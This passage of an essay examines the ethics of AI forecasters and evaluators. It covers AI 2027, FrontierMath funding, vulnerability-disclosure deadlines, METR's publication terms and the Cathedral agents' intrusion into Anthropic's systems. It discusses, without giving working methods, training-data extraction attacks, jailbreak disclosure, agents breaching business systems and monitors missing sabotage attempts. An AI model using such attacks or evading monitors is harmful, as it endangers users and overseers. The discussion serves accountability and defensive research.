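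Kendall was right that analysts kept at a distance tend to answer the wrong questions. Suppose an official is deciding whether to pay for better protection of the power grid. A forecast that AI will enable a major attack within two years won't help her much unless it also includes an estimate of how much the protection would reduce the chance. Kendall was in effect asking for conditional forecasts, and an analyst can make them without recommending anything.

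The CIA's later history partly supports both men. In the early 1960s the agency moved from central Washington to Virginia, and its analysts grew more inward-looking. Many assumed that good work would attract attention by itself. Robert Gates, who ran the agency's analysis from 1982 to 1986, observed that the analysts knew how every government worked except their own, and he pushed them to work more closely with policymakers. In 1991, when the president nominated him to lead the CIA, former colleagues accused him of having slanted reports on the Soviet Union to please his superiors, which he denied.

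Kent led the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967 and grew more cautious about contact with policymakers. He warned one colleague that analysts who spent time with them would "begin to serve power rather than truth". In his last published words on the subject, he wrote that analysts who try too hard for influence may end up with none, because officials will see them as just another voice in the policy debate. An AI forecaster could follow both Kent and Kendall by letting officials propose the questions but not showing them her answers until she has finished.

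### "AI 2027"

Some AI forecasters openly hope to change the future they describe. On April 3, 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligent AI. In one ending, the race continues and the AI wipes out humanity. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people survive, but a small group holds most of the power.

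*AI 2027* describes its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives accuracy as its goal. It is also meant to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards better futures. A footnote, which *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes, denies that the forecasters wanted a self-fulfilling prophecy and says they hoped the events would not happen. These aims are compatible, since an accurate forecast of a bad outcome can help people avoid it. But the more the forecast helps them do so, the less accurate it will look.

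Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, thought the scenario might have the wrong effect. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she complains that its polished story and emphasis on the team's forecasting credentials make the future seem inevitable, and that it does little to show readers where they could change that future. By her account, Kokotajlo replied that the team didn't expect to have much influence and would publish recommendations later. Huang suspected that he underrated his influence. She had a point, because within weeks Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer that he had read the scenario.

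This kind of influence could be dangerous. If executives come to believe that their rivals will race whatever happens, they may speed up too, and the forecast would then help cause the race.

The title also misled some people. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median date for the explosion in AI abilities had moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing the story "would be annoying". A forecaster's most likely year can be earlier than her median. If she gives 10% to the years before 2027, 25% to 2027 and 20% to 2028, and spreads the rest thinly over later years, 2027 is her most likely year, but she thinks the event will probably come later. The team added a note explaining this in November 2025.

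A Brier score grades probabilities, so it can't be applied to a long story like *AI 2027*. But the story included many figures that people could check, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. By their main measure, AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. They published this result even though it weakened their warning.

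METR's November assessment of Anthropic then moved them the other way. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Less than three months earlier, even the highest of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. They reported this miss too. In the same post, they called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI.

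Some forecasters warn of danger if AI development doesn't slow down, and they also call for a slowdown. If they get one, nobody will be able to score their forecast, because it applies only without a slowdown, and critics may say that the danger was never real.

The team has separated its advice from its forecasts more clearly in another scenario. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends an international deal to delay superintelligence and predicts only the deal's effects. Announcing the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say their mission is to help make advanced AI "go well". Their aim isn't neutral, but a reader who knows this can still check their numbers.

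### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Forecasters of AI progress also rely on benchmark scores, so a doubtful score can mislead even careful forecasters. In November 2024, the research nonprofit Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Many people assumed that no AI company could see the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them. That day, Epoch revised its paper to thank OpenAI for its support.

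In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians involved had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied, "We made a mistake". He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing who paid for the benchmark or that OpenAI could see much of it. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on the problems.

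Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave more details. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. The contract had not stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians that some AI company was paying, and Epoch admitted that it should have informed them more systematically. It promised to disclose funding and data access from the outset in future.

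The verbal promise did not rule out every advantage, because a company can gain from a benchmark without training on it. Suppose OpenAI had tested 20 versions of a model, each with an expected score of 20% on 300 problems. If their scores varied independently, the best version would score about 24% by chance. Some commenters also worried that frequent testing would help OpenAI find better ways to build models. Other companies did not have the same access, so they were not competing on equal terms.

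The 50 problems were a sensible but weak safeguard. A model expected to solve 25% of such problems would usually score between 13% and 37% on a set that small, so only a large distortion would be obvious. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had used more computing power, an earlier version of the model and a somewhat different set of problems, so the difference doesn't show that the company broke its promise.

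Epoch has followed its new disclosure policy in at least some places. For example, Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) includes a note about OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists later work with OpenAI, including an audit of the benchmark in 2026. Epoch found and corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. A forecaster who relied on the old scores would have been roughly right about which models were best at mathematics but would have underestimated how good they were.

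Epoch calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether progress in AI is good, and it makes no policy recommendations, though it admits to an "opinionated view" of which questions matter most. It also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor companies, so it could profit if one of its forecasts persuaded investors to buy AI shares. A diversified portfolio makes that incentive small, but Epoch could remove it by selling those shares.

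## The security researcher's rules of disclosure

Epoch's contract with OpenAI kept OpenAI's funding of a benchmark secret. Security researchers often find something more dangerous, such as a flaw that lets strangers read people's email or shut down a hospital's computers. The vendor (the company or project that makes the software) usually wants time to fix the flaw and sometimes wants it kept secret. Researchers have argued for decades over how long they should keep quiet about flaws.

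### Three models of disclosure

Under non-disclosure, a researcher tells nobody about a flaw, or tells the vendor and never publishes. Attackers then have to find the flaw themselves. Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, defended a milder form of secrecy in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), after self-spreading programs such as Code Red infected hundreds of thousands of computers. He was happy for researchers to discuss flaws but wanted them to stop publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting them.

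Under full disclosure, the researcher publishes everything at once. Locksmiths argued over this practice long before programmers did. In 1851 the American Alfred Charles Hobbs picked two of Britain's most trusted locks in London, and people complained that such demonstrations taught burglars their trade. A book based on his work replied that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than honest people could teach them. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in 2007 that vendors tend to treat a secret flaw as a public relations problem and repair it only when customers find out.

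Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the vendor privately and publishes once a patch is available. In the original form of this practice, the vendor chooses the publication date. According to Google Project Zero (2019), a team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software, researchers at Google worked this way for more than a decade. Many patches took over six months, and some never came. Many researchers now also set a deadline.

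Much of the disagreement depends on how often attackers find the same flaws. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, estimated in 2017 that outsiders find about 6% of secret flaws within a year. That same year Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris put the figure at 15% to 20% for a different set of software. The chance that someone else finds a secret flaw within 90 days is about 5% at a yearly rate of 20%, and about 1.5% at a yearly rate of 6%. Both estimates predate AI agents that search for flaws, so the rates are probably higher now.

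### How a deadline works

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports between researchers and vendors since 1988. By default, it discloses a flaw 45 days after first reporting it to the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. It may change the date if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the fix requires changing an established technical standard.

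Project Zero gives vendors 90 days. If the vendor releases a patch in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it. A vendor that needs slightly longer can ask for up to 14 extra days, but it has to commit to releasing the patch within them. If attackers are already using the flaw against real people, the 90 days shrink to 7. The rules in Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* lead to these dates, counting from the day the team reports the flaw:

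| What the vendor does | Details become public |
|---|---|
| Patches on day 47 | Day 77 |
| Patches on day 83 | Day 113 |
| Patches on day 100, after receiving a grace period | Day 120 |
| Has no patch by day 90 and promises none soon | Day 90 |
| Patches on day 5, when attackers are already using the flaw | Day 35 |

A dispute with Microsoft led to the grace period. In January 2015 Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before the scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked the team to wait. Chris Betz of Microsoft complained that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". The following month, MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported the new policy, which added the grace period and kept deadlines from falling on weekends and public holidays.

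In a newer revision, on trial since July 2025, Project Zero publishes the vendor's name, the affected product and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, but no technical details. Willis (2025), announcing the change, attributed it to the "upstream patch gap", the delay before companies that build another company's code into their products pass its patches on to users. The early notice tells those companies that a patch is coming. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) expressed "mixed feelings" about the change. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws in Apple's macOS that the team had reported on October 30, with a deadline of January 28.

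Vendors mostly meet the deadlines. Of 1,927 flaws the team counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors patched 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. The other 60, about 3%, became public without a patch. The team compiled these figures on its own policy, and they don't show how fast vendors would have worked without a deadline. But Ashish Arora and colleagues provided some independent evidence in 2010, estimating that once a flaw is public, a vendor becomes nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

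### Whether a fixed deadline is impartial

A researcher who announces a deadline in advance and applies it to every vendor doesn't have to decide whether a vendor is acting in good faith or has a good excuse. She gives a company she admires the same 90 days as one she despises. A fixed deadline is especially useful for Google's Project Zero, because Google competes with many of the companies whose software the team examines. The team isn't independent of Google, but outsiders can check its publication dates to see whether it follows its own rule.

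Someone still has to choose the number of days, and that choice weighs users against vendors and some harms to users against others. Suppose researchers report 100 flaws, and vendors either finish each patch just before the deadline or miss it. They miss 30 deadlines if they have 45 days for each patch, but only 5 if they have 90. With the shorter deadline, the flaws stay secret and unpatched for a total of 4,500 days instead of 9,000, but 25 more of them become public without a patch. The shorter deadline is therefore better for users only if publishing an unpatched flaw does less harm than leaving one secret and unpatched for another 180 days (4,500/25). Anyone who also counts the burden on vendors of rushing will prefer a somewhat longer deadline.

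The rule reflects values, but the researcher weighed them before she knew whose software would be faulty. A vendor that thinks 90 days is too short can argue for 120 days for everyone.

The same deadline can be harder for some vendors to meet than for others. A company that runs a website may be able to repair it in an afternoon, while a chip maker has to change its design and then wait for phone manufacturers to pass on the change. Project Zero gives both 90 days. It has also noticed that some vendors prioritize its reports over those from researchers who set no deadline, so the rule may delay fixes for other flaws.

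Project Zero had extended its disclosure deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, but these included Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers, which it kept quiet for 216 days. They also included four flaws that could have let attackers take over phones through the internet. So the team went back to judging case by case when a mistake would have done the most harm. AI evaluators should expect to do the same, since the findings that alarm them most are the ones a company can most plausibly ask them to hold back.

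### Refusing to sell

A researcher can also sell a flaw instead of reporting it. Spyware companies, police forces and intelligence agencies buy exploits, which are working methods of attack. Buyers want the flaw to stay open, so most sales are a form of non-disclosure. In 2012 the French firm Vupen broke into Google's Chrome browser at a contest and refused to tell Google how. Its chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, told *Forbes* that he would not share the method even for $1 million, because he wanted to keep it for his customers.

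Other researchers refuse such customers. In 2013 Moxie Marlinspike, who later co-founded the messaging service Signal, published emails in which a Saudi telecoms company asked him to help intercept messages on apps such as WhatsApp and Twitter. He had declined. The American firm Netragard bought and sold exploits, and its customers included the Italian spyware company Hacking Team. After leaked files showed in 2015 that Hacking Team had done business with repressive governments, Netragard closed its exploit business, saying it could not adequately check its buyers' ethics.

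The Saudi company's representative defended the trade by telling Marlinspike that he might be indirectly helping terrorists if he refused. *Lawful Hacking* (2014), by Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze and colleagues, makes a much better case for some police use of exploits. It argues that it is safer for police to use existing flaws, with a court's permission, than for governments to make vendors build wiretaps into everyone's software. But it also argues that police should report the flaws to vendors. On that basis, a researcher could reasonably decide to sell only to buyers who answer to a court and will report the flaw to the vendor.

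Sellers also say that someone else will supply the exploit if they don't, but a broker that offers $1 million for a way into an iPhone presumably has few other sellers to choose from. Even a careful buyer can lose control of an exploit it bought or built. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England, spread through a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept for its own use until someone leaked it.

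A security researcher can refuse to sell a flaw to certain buyers and still do impartial research, since the buyer's identity doesn't affect whether the flaw is real. AI evaluators may face a similar choice, because criminals and some governments would pay for a reliable way past a model's safeguards. An evaluator should therefore decide who may receive such methods before she finds one.

### Veto and redaction in METR's contracts

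Most AI evaluators with deep access can't simply announce a deadline, because their contract with the company governs what they may publish. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication because they were worried about trade secrets.

METR's contract for its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report allowed Anthropic to redact or veto the review, which made the arrangement like coordinated disclosure without a deadline. Anthropic did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after hearing from the company.

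An unused veto can still affect a review, because reviewers may soften a first draft they know the company can block. A veto can also hide the worst cases, as a silent exit can. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and the companies block three of the critical ones. Readers then see six favourable reviews out of seven, or 86% instead of 60%.

The terms have since improved. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under the new arrangement. Anthropic can still redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that it has done so and tell readers whether the findings depend on what is missing. So a company can no longer suppress a bad review without anyone knowing it existed. It can still leave readers with little to check, as Anthropic did with METR's November assessment.

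METR's right to reveal that redactions exist is similar to Project Zero's early notices. In both cases, the public learns that something is there but not what it is. But each Project Zero notice comes with a date for publishing the details. The AI Evaluator Forum has called for time-limited redactions, and evaluators could ask for them in their contracts. A redaction might expire after a year unless the company gave a new reason for keeping it. If the leading companies are only months apart, as Amodei says, most of what Anthropic redacted in November 2026 should be much less useful to its competitors by November 2027.

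Evaluators can also show how a company's comments changed their work. When METR revised its review of Anthropic's February risk report, it published both versions with a list of the differences. Readers could then judge whether METR had corrected mistakes or given in to pressure.

Outside its formal reports, METR says very little about the companies it works with. It tells staff not to comment on AI developers based on non-public information, and trains them with mock questioning. It treats even confirming that it lacks access to something as a possible leak. If staff said "we haven't tested that model" whenever it was true and "no comment" otherwise, people would soon learn that "no comment" meant METR had tested the model. Giving the same answer in both cases makes METR's silence less informative, so outsiders have less reason to take it as an all-clear. But if staff learn in private that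 a company is careless, the policy leaves them few ways to tell the public except through a report that the company can redact.

### When nobody can patch the flaw

A deadline encourages a vendor to write a patch, but many AI flaws have no complete patch. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later. They pointed out that a company can block one method of attack without fixing the underlying weakness, which is that the model has memorised the data.

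Carmakers have had this problem with hardware. In 2012 three researchers in Britain and the Netherlands told a chip manufacturer about a weakness in the anti-theft system of many cars. A simple software update could not fix cars already on the road. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded the English High Court to block the researchers' paper, and they published it in 2015 with one sentence removed. The delay was very long, but readers got nearly all the argument and could see that something was missing.

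Project Zero's defence of publishing unpatched flaws doesn't carry over well to AI. The team argues that it usually reveals only one part of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have managed without its help. But a trick for getting past a chatbot's safeguards may be a paragraph of ordinary English that anyone could copy. It might also work on other companies' models. If people can download the model and run it themselves, its developer can't make them install a safer version.

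An evaluator could therefore publish different parts of a finding at different times. Within a week of telling the company, she could name the model and the general type of hazard. After 90 days she could publish how serious the problem was and whether it had improved, for instance that the model gave dangerous help in 40 of 500 attempts at first and still did in 35. She could keep the method from the public for as long as it worked, but share it with a government institute and with other developers whose models might have the same weakness. For a model that isn't yet public, the release date might be a better deadline than a fixed number of days, unless the company's internal use of the model is itself dangerous.

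Even the early notice carries some risk. Project Zero thinks announcing a flaw in part of Android gives attackers no useful information, because all complicated software has flaws. Likewise, few attackers would be surprised that a chatbot's safeguards can fail. But if an evaluator announced that one model out of twenty could help design a virus, she would be telling attackers which model to try. For the most serious hazards, she might have to tell only a regulator at first and publish once the company has restricted access.

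Many findings don't help attackers. If a company has missed its own safety threshold, or its model lies to users more often than the last one did, publishing this mainly informs customers, officials and the company's rivals. A company that wants to keep such a result secret indefinitely can't cite the risk of attack as its reason.

### Flaw reports and safe harbours

Researchers who test public AI models without an invitation have no contract to protect them. A company's terms of service may forbid the tests, and the company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. The researchers may not know whom to tell about a flaw. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop where Carlini, who used to test conventional software, contrasted that field's established disclosure rules with the ad hoc process for AI. If a flaw in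 one company's model also affects every business that has built a product on it, the researcher has no obvious list of people to warn.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues had proposed two kinds of protection earlier that year, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for that research. Since companies might protect only researchers they liked, the proposal would let universities or nonprofits help decide who qualifies, and let researchers appeal suspensions.

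Longpre and a larger group developed the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They recommended a standard form for reporting AI flaws, with rules of conduct for the researchers who use it. They also wanted developers to accept reports about a wide range of flaws and give safe harbour to the people who send them. Finally, they proposed a coordination centre, roughly like CERT/CC for software, to pass each report to everyone affected.

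The breadth of these proposals matters because the existing protection is narrow. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. But a researcher who tests whether a model gives worse medical advice to black patients isn't looking for a security flaw in the usual sense. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued at the Stanford workshop that the law should explicitly cover research on risks like bias and discrimination. A law that protects only people who look for security flaws will influence which hazards outsiders study.

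A safe harbour protects a criminal posing as a researcher only if they follow the rules, report the flaw and harm nobody, which helps the company. Writing rules that companies and researchers will interpret the same way is harder than answering the objection that criminals could pose as researchers.

### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents used flaws in business software that Anthropic used. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal messages, but not its models, its source code or customers'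 conversations with Claude. Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and had shut off the access that day.

According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said that it had followed research standards. Both could be right, because a company sets the conditions of permission in its own bug bounty, while research standards are looser customs shared in the field. By those customs, a researcher should take only the data she needs to prove the flaw, keep that data safe and report the flaw promptly.

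Cathedral did report the flaw. Opening the pay records is harder to justify, since it could probably have proved that its agents had got in without looking at the records. Its best defence would be that nobody takes a flaw seriously until they see what it exposes. AI agents complicate this, because an agent that works for hours without supervision may open many private files before a person can tell it to stop. Outsiders would need the agents' logs to judge whether Cathedral kept its access to a minimum.

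Cathedral also stood to gain, because a startup that breaks into a famous AI company gets a lot of publicity. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, notes Cathedral's links to DOGE, the government cost-cutting project that Musk once led. Musk's company SpaceX also competes with Anthropic. These links are a good reason to check Cathedral's claims about how serious the flaw was. They don't show that Musk was involved in the test, and Anthropic confirmed that the access was real.

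Because nobody invited Cathedral, Anthropic couldn't veto its findings and had no future access to withhold. METR gave up some of that freedom in exchange for far more information. But the case for testing AI models without permission doesn't extend easily to breaking into offices' computer systems. Someone who tries to trick a public chatbot from her own account mostly risks that account, whereas Cathedral's agents reached the private details of employees who had never agreed to take part.

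## Whether evaluators should advocate policy

A security researcher who publishes a flaw usually wants one vendor to fix it. An evaluator who finds the same weakness at four AI companies may conclude that the country needs a new law, and she may be one of the few people who know enough to help write it. If she publicly calls for the law, some readers will wonder whether she tested the companies to build a case for it.

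### From a finding to a campaign

People use the word "advocacy" for several different acts. Suppose an evaluator has AI agents attempt 200 acts of sabotage, and a company's monitors miss 30 of them. She could do any of four things with this result:

- Report it: "The monitors missed 30 of 200 attempts."
- Say what it implies under a stated goal: "If the government wants monitors that miss no more than 1 attempt in 100, these are not good enough."
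- Recommend a policy: "Congress should make every large developer let outsiders test its monitors."
- Campaign for the policy, for instance by organising an open letter and lobbying undecided senators.

(Correcting someone who misuses the figure is still part of reporting it.)

A senator who thinks 1 in 100 is far too strict can accept the statement about implications, because the evaluator has not said the goal is good. Weber thought science could tell people what they would have to do to reach a goal, but not whether to want it. To recommend the law, the evaluator must also believe that the tests are worth what they cost and that Congress would write sensible rules, and she learned little about either by testing monitors. Once she campaigns, she wants to win, which gives her a reason not to mention that most of the 30 missed attempts were trivial.

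### Pielke's four roles

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, described four roles for scientists in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He imagined a visitor to a town who asks where to eat. A pure scientist hands over some research on nutrition and leaves. A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as which restaurants serve vegetarian food. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice by getting the visitor to eat at one restaurant. An honest broker tries to widen the choice, or at least make it clearer, by describing all the restaurants and letting the visitor decide.

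Pielke considered all four roles legitimate. He objected to "stealth issue advocacy", in which scientists claim only to be reporting the science while promoting a particular policy. He also thought the right role depended on the dispute. People in the path of a tornado all want to survive, so they mainly need to know where it is heading. People who disagree about abortion want different things, and more data won't settle their disagreement. AI policy resembles both cases. Almost nobody wants AI agents to shut down a hospital, but people disagree about how much economic growth or military advantage they would give up to prevent it.

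One person can rarely know all the options, so Pielke thought groups with varied expertise and opinions made better honest brokers. Congress used to have such a group, the Office of Technology Assessment, which set out options without choosing between them. Critics accused it of bias anyway, and Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

Those critics may have had a point, because the choice of which options to include can favour one of them. Mandatory audits look extreme if an evaluator lists them with no audits and voluntary audits, but moderate if she lists them with voluntary audits and a ban on training larger models. Psychologists have found that people are often drawn to the middle option. She can't avoid the problem by listing everything, because some options deserve no space and people disagree about which.

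Whether to recommend an agreement with China to slow down AI depends partly on Chinese politics, about which an AI evaluator has no special knowledge. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about China at a hearing in September 2026. Senator Joni Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let AI agents operate unchecked. If Ernst is right, such an agreement is hardly worth considering, but if Gallego is right, it could be one of the best options.

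The objection shows that an honest broker can't be neutral in effect, but she still differs from an advocate. She can ask supporters of a ban and opponents of all regulation to add options, and she can say who proposed each one. Readers can then see whose ideas she included and complain if theirs are missing.

### What advocacy and silence might cost

An evaluator who advocates policy could lose her access. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily doesn't have to admit one who has lobbied to have it fined, and if it refuses, the public would lose her findings as well as her opinions.

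Advocating policy could also bias an evaluator's tests. Reasonable analyses of the same data can give very different answers, as METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration did. An evaluator who had spent months campaigning for a law that applied once the pace of progress doubled could sincerely convince herself that she should present the highest estimate first. She could reduce this risk by choosing her analysis before she saw the data, or by letting a colleague who had stayed out of the campaign choose it.

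On the other side, people with rare knowledge may have a duty to share it. An evaluator might notice that companies could satisfy a bill's requirement to "monitor all AI agents" with monitors that miss nearly everything. If she says nothing, the companies' lobbyists will still talk to the people drafting the bill. A blog post from Massey University makes a similar complaint about climate science, saying that interest groups have filled the space scientists left. But the duty covers only her expertise. She can tell senators whether a test would catch sabotage, but she is no better placed than they are to decide how much economic growth to give up for it.

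Evaluators who say nothing about policy still have opinions, and their silence would do little to reassure critics who suspect them because of their ties to effective altruism. If an evaluator admits that she wants a slowdown, readers can examine her alarming results more carefully, but admitting a bias doesn't remove it. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, advisers helped other people estimate how much money was in a jar of coins. Some advisers were paid more if the estimates were high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. The bias in that experiment came from money, but an evaluator who has declared her politics might also feel freer to exaggerate.

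Many people seem to want scientific advice without scientists getting involved in politics. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that 55.6% of Germans surveyed in September 2019 agreed that political decisions about climate change should be based on science, and 81% of those surveyed in April 2020 agreed when asked about COVID-19. Agreement that "it is not up to scientists to get involved in politics" also rose. Someone could consistently hold both views by wanting scientists to report findings and explain their implications, and politicians to make the decisions.

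### Two experiments on trust

In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether advocacy damages a scientist's credibility. They showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. The post had six versions. In four of them, Wilson described a recent finding, discussed the risks of climate change, gave the pros and cons of several policies, or called for action without saying what kind. In the other two, he supported a specific policy, either limiting carbon emissions from coal power plants or building more nuclear plants.

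The publisher's release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), reports that neither Wilson's credibility nor his colleagues' suffered in five of the six versions. Only the nuclear version hurt his credibility, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes the damage as slight. He lost no credibility when he supported limits on coal, so people were probably reacting to nuclear power rather than to advocacy itself.

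If the groups were equal in size, about 200 people read each version, so the margin of error in comparing two versions was roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The experiment would usually have missed a loss of credibility half that size.

Some of the same researchers later tested 2,453 people on four topics. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) found that recommending a solution sometimes raised a scientist's credibility and in one case lowered it. They later discovered errors in their data and published new figures in a *Correction* (2019), but their conclusions did not change. In the corrected figures, a controversial recommendation about flu reduced credibility compared with giving information only (a coefficient of −0.38), while one about severe weather increased it (0.26). For climate change the difference was almost zero.

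Another experiment found much more damage. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans the following summer and randomly assigned half to read a summary of the endorsement and half to read about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covered the 3,885 who preferred Biden or Donald Trump.

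| Effect of reading about the endorsement | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that *Nature* is well informed (standard deviations) | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Trust that *Nature* is unbiased (standard deviations) | −0.63 | +0.05, not significant |
| Trust that US scientists are unbiased (standard deviations) | −0.16 | +0.02, not significant |

The loss of trust also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who had not seen the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article. The endorsement reduced this by 14.2 percentage points, to about 23%. There was hardly any sign, however, that the endorsement changed what either group thought of the candidates.

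These results differ mainly because the experiments tested different acts. Wilson supported policies, and participants rated all his posts as more scientific than political, according to *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation by a member of Kotcher's team. *Nature* endorsed a candidate, which implied that Trump's voters were backing the wrong man. Zhang also reported the effect on each side separately, and an average can hide a very large loss on one side. Averaged over both groups, trust in *Nature*'s knowledge fell by only about 0.27 standard deviations. Kotcher's team found that conservatives trusted Wilson less than other people did, whether or not he advocated anything.

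An evaluator who recommends audits is more like Wilson than like *Nature*, at least while both American parties are internally divided over AI policy. At the September hearing, the Republican Ernst and the Democrat Gary Peters both worried about falling behind China. Josh Hawley, the Republican chair, was planning a bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy to punish developers whose agents hack other people's computers. If one party adopted mandatory audits as its cause, recommending them could damage an evaluator's credibility as much as an endorsement would.

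Evaluators are institutions, like *Nature*, and Eos notes that people might have reacted differently if an institution had made Wilson's statements. Evaluators also depend more on AI companies than on the public. An evaluator can survive if the average American trusts it slightly less, but not if the few companies with the most advanced models all refuse to give it access. Neither experiment tested how executives respond to advocacy.

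Zhang's results offer some support for declaring opinions early. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement damaged trust in *Nature* two to three times as much for those who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as for those who were sure it had happened. But those who expected it may already have trusted the journal less for that reason, so some of the damage may have occurred before the experiment began.

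Avoiding recommendations doesn't guarantee a neutral reputation. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* found that even when scientists only discuss risks, such as those of marijuana or climate change, this can affect how people see the scientists' politics. An evaluator who reports only on loss of control may therefore seem to have taken a side before she recommends anything.

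### The Red Cross and Médecins Sans Frontières

Humanitarian organisations also depend on access that someone else can withdraw. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visits prisoners of war, talks to them without guards present and reports what it finds in confidence to the authorities holding them. In return for this confidentiality, the authorities usually let it come back. In October 2003, ICRC delegates found prisoners held naked in dark cells at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and complained privately to American officers. The public learned about the abuse from photographs the following spring.

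Silence can be a much worse mistake. In October 1942 the ICRC decided not to issue a public appeal about the treatment of civilians, although its members knew that the Nazis were deporting Jews. It has since acknowledged its response to the Holocaust as a failure.

French doctors and journalists founded Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in 1971. Some of the doctors had worked for the Red Cross during the Nigerian civil war and resented having to keep quiet about what they saw. MSF came to treat bearing public witness as part of its work. In 1985 its French section accused Ethiopia's government of using famine relief to force people into a resettlement in which many died. In response, the government expelled the section, and its Ethiopian patients lost their doctors.

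The two organisations are less different than their reputations suggest. The ICRC says it may publicly denounce violations of the laws of war if they are serious and repeated, its delegates saw them or have reliable evidence of them, private efforts have failed, and publicity would help the victims. It also reserves the right to publish a whole confidential report if a government publishes extracts. It has campaigned for general rules too, including the ban on landmines in the 1990s, and could do so while remaining neutral because the ban would apply to both sides in a war. An AI evaluator could similarly argue for a law that covers every developer while applying the same standards in her report on each.

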